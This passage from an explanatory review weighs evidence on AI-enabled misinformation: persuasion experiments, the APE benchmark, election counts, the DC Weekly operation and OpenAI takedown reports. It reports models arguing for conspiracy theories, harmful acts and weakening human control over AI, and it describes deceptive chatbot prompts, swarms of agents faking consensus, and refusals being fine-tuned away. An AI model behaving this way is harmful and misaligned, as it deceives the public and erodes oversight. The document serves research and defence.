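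A wrong verdict with no explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The verdict alone therefore accounted for about 70% of the total change in both cases. Explanations that did not logically support their conclusion were less convincing, but people who scored well on a test of careful thinking were not clearly better protected.

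Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This is weak evidence that lies are more persuasive, because the comparison is based on the size of the change in either direction, and anyone who starts out roughly right has further to move when the system is wrong. The researchers had also filtered GPT-3's output for good explanations, so the results show what a selective propagandist could achieve rather than what the model would produce unaided.

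### What listeners already know

Four experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 help explain why truth seems to have an advantage in some studies and not in others. In Jones, Wong and colleagues' *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. When students were unsure of an answer, GPT-4.5 was just as persuasive arguing for the wrong answer as for the right one. But the first conversation was always about a question the student felt confident about. When the model disagreed with the student in that conversation, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong.

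True claims therefore seem to persuade better than false ones when listeners know enough to test what they hear. This fits the equal effects in the GPT-4o experiments, where the researchers had chosen people who were unsure. It also suggests that misinformation works best on unfamiliar subjects, such as medical supplies in Syria.

The final experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers on questions people had felt confident about. GPT-5 persuaded people 78% of the time when it argued for the truth and 63% when it argued for a falsehood, a difference just small enough that it could be chance. Human advisers succeeded 65% and 33% of the time, respectively. People may be less able than a model to argue convincingly for something false, but the experiment was too small to establish that the gap between truth and falsehood differs between human advisers and GPT-5.

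Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn to distrust an adviser that is always wrong. When students saw the correct answer after every conversation, they agreed with GPT-4.5 on the final question 95% of the time if it had been right about the previous four, and 61% of the time if it had been wrong about all of them. When students weren't shown the correct answers, the figures were 90% and 89%. People reading about politics or distant events seldom get feedback that quickly, so a chatbot that misleads them could keep their trust for a long time.

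Warning people that a chatbot will try to persuade them has had mixed results. In *Just the Facts*, the warning did not detectably weaken the chatbot's effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a British experiment with 1,500 people using the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, found that disclosing persuasive intent did reduce persuasion. One version of its label quoted the chatbot's actual instructions, including one to conceal its goal, which is much more alarming than a general notice. This experiment tested persuasion in general, and the experiments on falsehoods used no models newer than early 2026.

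### Refusing to argue for a falsehood

A model that refuses to argue for a falsehood cannot persuade people of it. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval, a benchmark that measures how often a model tries to persuade, whether or not it succeeds. The model under test talks with a second model that plays a sceptical person, and a third model judges whether each message is an attempt to persuade. Because no human takes part in the conversations, researchers can include topics that would be unethical to test on people. The benchmark has 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, weakening human control over AI, and plainly harmful acts such as mass murder. The judge's verdicts matched human raters' verdicts 84% of the time.

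Most of the models tested in 2025 argued for nearly every conspiracy theory they were given. GPT-4o also tried to persuade on 59 of the 100 plainly harmful topics, though it refused every direct request for help with the same acts. Its safety training apparently stopped it from helping with crimes much more reliably than from persuading someone to commit them.

FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark, reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that it shared the results with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that newer versions of their models made far fewer harmful attempts. The improvement did not last at every company. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for plainly harmful acts, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request.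 The first two models still refused only 15% to 20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for weakening human control.

In the fourth experiment by Costello and colleagues, OpenAI's next version, GPT-5.2, mostly declined to promote conspiracy theories, while Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, promoted them in 97% of conversations. Some of this contrast may come from the tests themselves, since the prompt in that experiment openly allowed invented evidence, which may have made GPT-5.2 more likely to refuse. Results also vary with a model's settings. Gemini 3 Pro argued for plainly harmful acts about 90% of the time with little reasoning and about 25% of the time with more. A refusal rate therefore describes one version under one set of conditions, and testers have to measure it again for each new release. Outsiders can do this with the benchmark, which is available as *APE*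 in Inspect Evals, the UK government's public library of AI tests.

GPT-5.2 shows that a developer can build a capable model that mostly won't promote conspiracy theories. This protects people who use the model through a company's website or app, even if that company writes a deceptive prompt. It does much less to stop a propagandist, who can choose among many models and needs only one that complies. The instruction to be accurate has the same weakness, because a propagandist writing the prompt can leave it out.

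Open-weight models are the hardest to safeguard because people can run their own copies, which OpenAI's decisions about GPT-5.2 don't affect. Some open-weight models refuse by default, and Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was among the more cautious models in the 2025 tests. But a propagandist can fine-tune the refusals away, and even a model that small can be made highly persuasive.

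## Whether cheap false content changes what the public believes

A persuasive model is no use to a propagandist until people read what it writes. The argument's fifth premise is that a cheaper supply of false content changes what people believe or do. This premise concerns whole populations, whereas most experiments on persuasion paid people to read or talk. A rough calculation connects the two:

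$$\text{change in public opinion} \approx \text{share of the public reached} \times \text{persuasive effect}$$

If a false article raises agreement with its claim by 10 percentage points among its readers, and 1% of the public reads it, agreement across the whole public rises by 0.1 points. Cutting the cost of writing the article by two-thirds doesn't directly change how persuasive it is or how many people read it. Cheaper content could only change public belief indirectly. More articles might reach more people, or people might come to believe a claim because they keep seeing it, but researchers disagree about both effects.

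### The demand-side objection

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. They argue that extra supply would matter only if false stories were scarce or if many people wanted some they could not find, and they see no evidence of either. The web is already full of free false posts that almost nobody notices, while good journalism is often behind a paywall. Yet the average internet user consumes very little misinformation, and a small group of very active users consumes most of it. These users have the same access as everyone else, but tend to distrust institutions or be strong partisans. Conspiracy theories are likewise easy to find online in every country, but they are more popular in more corrupt ones.

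A person can read only so many posts in a day, so a new false post has to compete with existing ones and with sport and family news. Someone who wants to mislead may also gain little from better fakes, because they can already put a false caption on a real photograph or slow down a video. Fact-checkers struggle more with these "cheapfakes" than with sophisticated forgeries.

Simon, Altay and Mercier estimate that language models would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to benefit misinformation more overall. The range depends on how rare false news is. If 1% of the news that people read is false, reliable articles outnumber false ones by 99 to 1, so a 1% gain in the appeal of reliable news offsets a 99% gain in the appeal of false news. If 5% is false, the ratio is 19 to 1. But this calculation treats every article as equally important,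 which is doubtful. Someone who has read 99 accurate articles about an election may still miss the vote because of one false post about when the polls close.

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, add that mass persuasion usually fails even when it is well funded. The 2024 American election cycle cost more than $15 billion. Yet Kalla and Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and found an average effect of zero on how Americans vote in general elections. In another experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

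These results seem hard to reconcile with those for chatbots that shifted opinions by 10 points or more. The gap is partly due to people ignoring most advertisements. The subject also matters, and false claims about unfamiliar subjects could have an effect even if the average effect on votes is zero.

Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from rich democracies with many competing news outlets, and that models might do more harm elsewhere. Simon and Altay also accept that machine-written content could have a stronger effect where few other messages circulate. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risks for Africa, which the sceptics' evidence barely covers.

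The objection also relies on people getting most of their news from a few outlets they trust. Simon and Altay point out that a model can improve a video but can do little to make its source more trustworthy, so a shaky phone recording shared by the BBC will have more influence than a polished one from a stranger. But a propagandist who gets a false story into a trusted outlet can reach people who never went looking for misinformation.

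### Elections in 2024 and 2026

Nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote in 2023 and 2024, and many commentators predicted that AI would flood those elections with convincing fakes. Simon and Altay collected counts of how much AI-made content researchers and fact-checkers actually found:

| Place | What was counted | Share made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
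| Bangladesh | Content examined by fact-checkers | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
| United States | Election misinformation tracked by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms | Under 1% |
| Worldwide | 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1.35% |

The Alan Turing Institute found only 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. In an earlier count, which Government Technology describes, the institute found AI interference in 19 of more than 100 national elections, and no clear sign that the results differed from what polls had predicted.

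The best-known exception is Slovakia's 2023 election. Two days before the vote, a fake recording went viral in which the leading pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging it. The pro-Russian candidate won, but nobody knows how many votes the recording changed. Researchers who studied the case attribute the result more to distrust of institutions and existing sympathy for Russia.

Fact-checkers can often tell that a video is synthetic, but they have no dependable way to tell whether a language model wrote a thirty-word post. The other 94% to 99%, which all these counts class as ordinary misinformation, may therefore include machine-written text. The counts also give equal weight to a post that ten people saw and one that ten million saw.

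The election results are better evidence. Simon and Altay argue that if AI content had swayed many voters, the results would have differed noticeably from the polls. That rules out a large effect, but polls are often wrong by two or three points, so a shift of half a point would go unnoticed even if it decided a close race. Simon and Altay accept that subtler effects are possible.

There is less evidence about 2026. Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, noted in August that millions of people now use chatbots to look up and create information about elections. In surveys from 2024 and 2025, only 5% to 7% of people said they got news from such tools. Hendrix was interviewing Larry Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that had just published a brief on whether AI fights or fuels election disinformation. The interview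 took place before the November vote, so it doesn't cover what happened in the election. The most complete counts still come from 2024, when models were weaker and could not run an account by themselves.

### Repetition and apparent consensus

The strongest argument for the fifth premise is that volume itself persuades. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to believe a statement after seeing it several times (the illusory truth effect). Repetition can also make them think that more people around them agree with it.

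People often have good reason to believe a claim more when others agree on it. Suppose someone gives a rumour a 10% chance of being true, and people are twice as likely to repeat it if it is true. After they hear it from five independent people, the odds rise from 1:9 to 32:9, a probability of about 78%. If all five copied it from the same source, they count as one witness, and the probability should rise only to about 18%. A propagandist who runs five accounts that seem unconnected can therefore raise the person's estimate to 78% when the evidence justifies only 18%.

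Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that AI agents could fake public agreement on a huge scale. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their tone and content, and adapt to people's reactions in real time. The agents need little human oversight and can work on several platforms at once. A swarm could join communities that have little contact with each other, introduce the same claim in each, and like its own posts so that the claim looks popular everywhere.

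Sceptics draw a different lesson from the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign than Schroeder and colleagues do in the swarm paper. In that campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute this partly to the use of human staff, who are expensive and slow to try new versions of a message, although they add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust. Their explanation is plausible but untested. If the content reached so few people because only committed partisans wanted it, more skilful accounts might reach the same partisans.

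Schroeder and colleagues say the harms depend on whether platforms reward coordinated posting and on how people respond, since they may move to smaller groups or rely more on established news outlets. One of the harms can occur even if nobody reads the original articles. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that the programs that collect training text for language models will pick them up. False claims could then reach people through a chatbot's answers.

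Simon and Altay doubt that repetition increases belief as much outside the laboratory. When researchers repeated false statements by Donald Trump, Republicans believed them more and Democrats less. In another study, the effect disappeared when people did not trust the source. But an agent that has spent months posing as a member of a group may well have the group's trust.

Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, tested whether a model makes repetition more effective. Campaigns often post one message word for word from many accounts, a tactic known as copypasta. The researchers took such messages from two American campaigns, one claiming that the 2020 presidential election had been stolen and the other that a secret elite was exploiting the COVID-19 pandemic. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the messages, which made the vocabulary 44%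 more varied while the meaning stayed about the same. The 1,200 participants then saw paraphrases, identical copies or unrelated posts. The table compares the first two groups with the third, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Outcome | Paraphrases | Identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the exact claim (six-point scale) | +0.13 (−0.02 to 0.29) | +0.01 (−0.15 to 0.16) |
| Perceived agreement with the broader story (separate scale) | +1.73 (0.25 to 3.21) | +1.20 (−0.28 to 2.68) |

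Neither paraphrases nor identical copies clearly raised belief. But people who saw the paraphrases thought that more people agreed with the broader false story, while the increase for identical copies could be due to chance. A direct comparison found no reliable difference between the two, so these results don't show that paraphrasing works better.

Repetition was unlikely to have much effect in this experiment because most participants would have heard of both conspiracy theories, and they rated the exact claims at only about 2.5 out of 6 on average. The illusory truth effect is strongest for statements people are unsure about. The perceived agreement also rose more among people who were less familiar with the subject, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. The experiment gives little evidence that a few repetitions change beliefs about famous claims, but it can't show how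 months of repetition would affect beliefs about an obscure one.

Paraphrasing has a more certain practical benefit, since it gets around rules against duplicate posts, like the one Twitter once announced. The AI-text detectors that Dash and colleagues tried also did badly at recognising the paraphrases.

### A Russian-linked website before and after GPT-3

DC Weekly posed as an American news website, with made-up journalists, until December 2023, when the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed that it belonged to a Russian influence operation. It had helped to spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated one claiming that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

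Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, saved the site's archive before the exposure. They studied 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, during which the operators switched to a language model. Until 20 September, the operators copied articles word for word from a few outlets, mainly the far-right site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian broadcaster RT, and often replaced the outlet's name with their own. After that date, the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles published elsewhere that day. The operators sometimes forgot to delete notes that the model had added. One note mentioned GPT-3, and others showed that the model had been told to sound cynical about NATO and the American government. The operators also had a model score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to rewrite.

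After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the earlier period. Wack and colleagues left out the two months before the switch because the site had slowed down then, and including them would have exaggerated the increase. They can't rule out that the operators also hired staff or changed their methods in other ways.

The range of topics also seems to have widened, though one of the measures is less convincing than it looks. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate what share $p_i$ of each article dealt with each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy:

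$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i$$

An article about a single topic scores zero, and the score rises as an article covers more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Because this is an average over individual articles, it measures how much each article mixes topics, not how many topics the site covers. A site with 28 articles, each on a different topic, would score zero.

The articles' sources provide better evidence. Before the switch, the operators needed articles that already had the right slant, which limited them to a few partisan sites. Afterwards, they could take a story from Fox News or translate one from Russian state media, and have the model add the slant. The site then covered guns and crime much more, even when the researchers allowed for its coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

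Wack and colleagues also ran a survey experiment, in which articles from after the switch were as persuasive as earlier ones and the site seemed no less credible. The operators therefore got more articles without losing persuasiveness, which supports the premise about cost much more than the premise about public belief. If each article attracted as many readers as before, the site's total influence would have risen by a factor of 2.4, but if the same visitors had more articles to choose from, it might not have risen at all. The archive doesn't record readership, so it can't show which happened.

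Most of the rewritten articles were filler that made DC Weekly look like a working newspaper, which made a fabricated story about yachts more believable. The demand-side objection largely doesn't account for this use of text, because filler can have this effect even if nobody wants it or reads it. Soon after the site was exposed, its operators set up several similar websites, which suggests they thought the method worked.

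### What Russian and Iranian operators did with ChatGPT

OpenAI publishes reports on the accounts it bans and rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign's content spreads. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of five campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel scored above 2. A score of 2 typically means that a campaign posted on several platforms but few real people shared its content.

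OpenAI banned several more groups of accounts in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), one was linked to Rybar, a Russian network that used ChatGPT to translate and write posts for its own channels. Rybar also seems to have supplied posts to X and Telegram accounts with no visible connection to it. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described bans on two groups of accounts that probably came from China. In *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that in August OpenAI banned a pro-Russian group that promoted an Israel-based think tank and used the names of real researchers.

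Two campaigns that OpenAI exposed on 8 October 2026, one Russian and one Iranian, spread much further. OpenAI rated the Russian one 5 and the Iranian one 4 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls them "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines".

The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, and mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Local researchers did most of its published work, apparently without knowing who employed them. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and less often to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In May, during protests in Bolivia, they released a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company seemed to say that the government would soon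 cut off water to La Paz. The government publicly denied it.

In another case, the operators claimed to have impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. The case involved no obvious machine-written article. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who support Bandera. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) also notes that the operators took credit for some events they had not caused, so their own reports are not a reliable measure of their success.

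The Iranian campaign relied much more on ChatGPT's writing. Its operators invented seven journalists, used the model to polish long articles and pitches to editors, and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that one outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. NBC News separately found at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors on the website Middle East Monitor. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies.

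In both campaigns, stories placed with established outlets reached more people than posts from fake accounts. The mass-produced comments went almost unnoticed, which supports the sceptics' view that finding an audience is harder than producing text. But the Iranian articles also show how a model can help a propagandist reach an established outlet's readers. Darren Linvill of Clemson, who worked on the DC Weekly study, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. The model seems to have mattered less to the Russian campaign. OpenAI found that both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before modern AI, with some of the work made easier.

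### What the threat reports miss

OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probable Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for video generators apparently made by other companies. A propagandist who runs an open-weight model on private computers leaves no record with any provider. Bans are also easy to get around, and both groups in the October report used software that disguised their location.

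The campaigns that providers catch are probably not typical. Linvill pointed out that OpenAI caught the Russian operators partly because they wrote their reports with ChatGPT, which a more careful group would have avoided. If 10 of 100 campaigns succeed, and providers catch half of the failures but only one of the successes, they will see 45 failures and one success, a success rate of about 2% instead of the true 10%. The low scores in most threat reports are therefore weak evidence that campaigns rarely work. In one case study, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* rates the public part of a campaign at the low end of category 2 but reports too little evidence to judge the covert part.

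A high score doesn't prove that a campaign changed anyone's mind, because the scale measures how far content spreads and who responds to it. Some propagandists seek out official responses. Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* describes Operation Overload, which emails its own fakes to hundreds of news organisations and fact-checkers and asks them to investigate. A published correction shows the fake to many people who would never otherwise have seen it, but also tells them it is false.

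Audience size is also poor evidence of belief. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* cites an estimate that Russia's 2016 campaign reached 126 million people on Facebook, but researchers still disagree about what effect it had. In the smaller Bolivian case, the government's denial shows that officials took the rumour seriously, but not whether the public believed it. Finding that out would have required asking people in La Paz whether they expected their water to be cut off, and comparing those who had heard the recording with similar people who had not.
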